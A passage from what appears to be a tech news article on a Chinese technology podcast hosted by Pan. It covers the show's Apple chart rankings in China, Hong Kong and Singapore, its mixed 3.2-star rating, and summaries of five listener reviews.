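Pan's show ranked 12th among technology podcasts in Apple's chart for China, 69th in Hong Kong and 84th in Singapore, according to Rephonic. Rephonic also listed it as having a similar audience to 疯投圈, a podcast co-hosted by Huang Hai, the investor TechNode had consulted about Kuaishou.

Its rating on the same directory was much less impressive, at 3.2 out of 5 from about 1,500 ratings. That average could reflect mostly lukewarm listeners or a sharply divided audience, since a split of 55% five-star and 45% one-star ratings would produce the same score. Both the chart and the reviews come largely from Apple's app, so they leave out most opinions expressed on Xiaoyuzhou.

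Of the five written reviews that Rephonic displayed, three gave one star and two gave three. One listener said the show was getting worse and asked Pan to make fewer, better episodes instead of piling up episodes and hours. Another thought the experts spoke without logic. A third complained that in an episode with Xie Mengyao, Xie was so eager to find the secret of success that the two speakers talked past each other. A listener in the United States was quite interested in the content but kept switching off after a few minutes because of the background noise, and asked whether Pan could upgrade his recording equipment. The remaining reviewer, in China, gave three stars and wrote that the podcast made them feel especially anxious.
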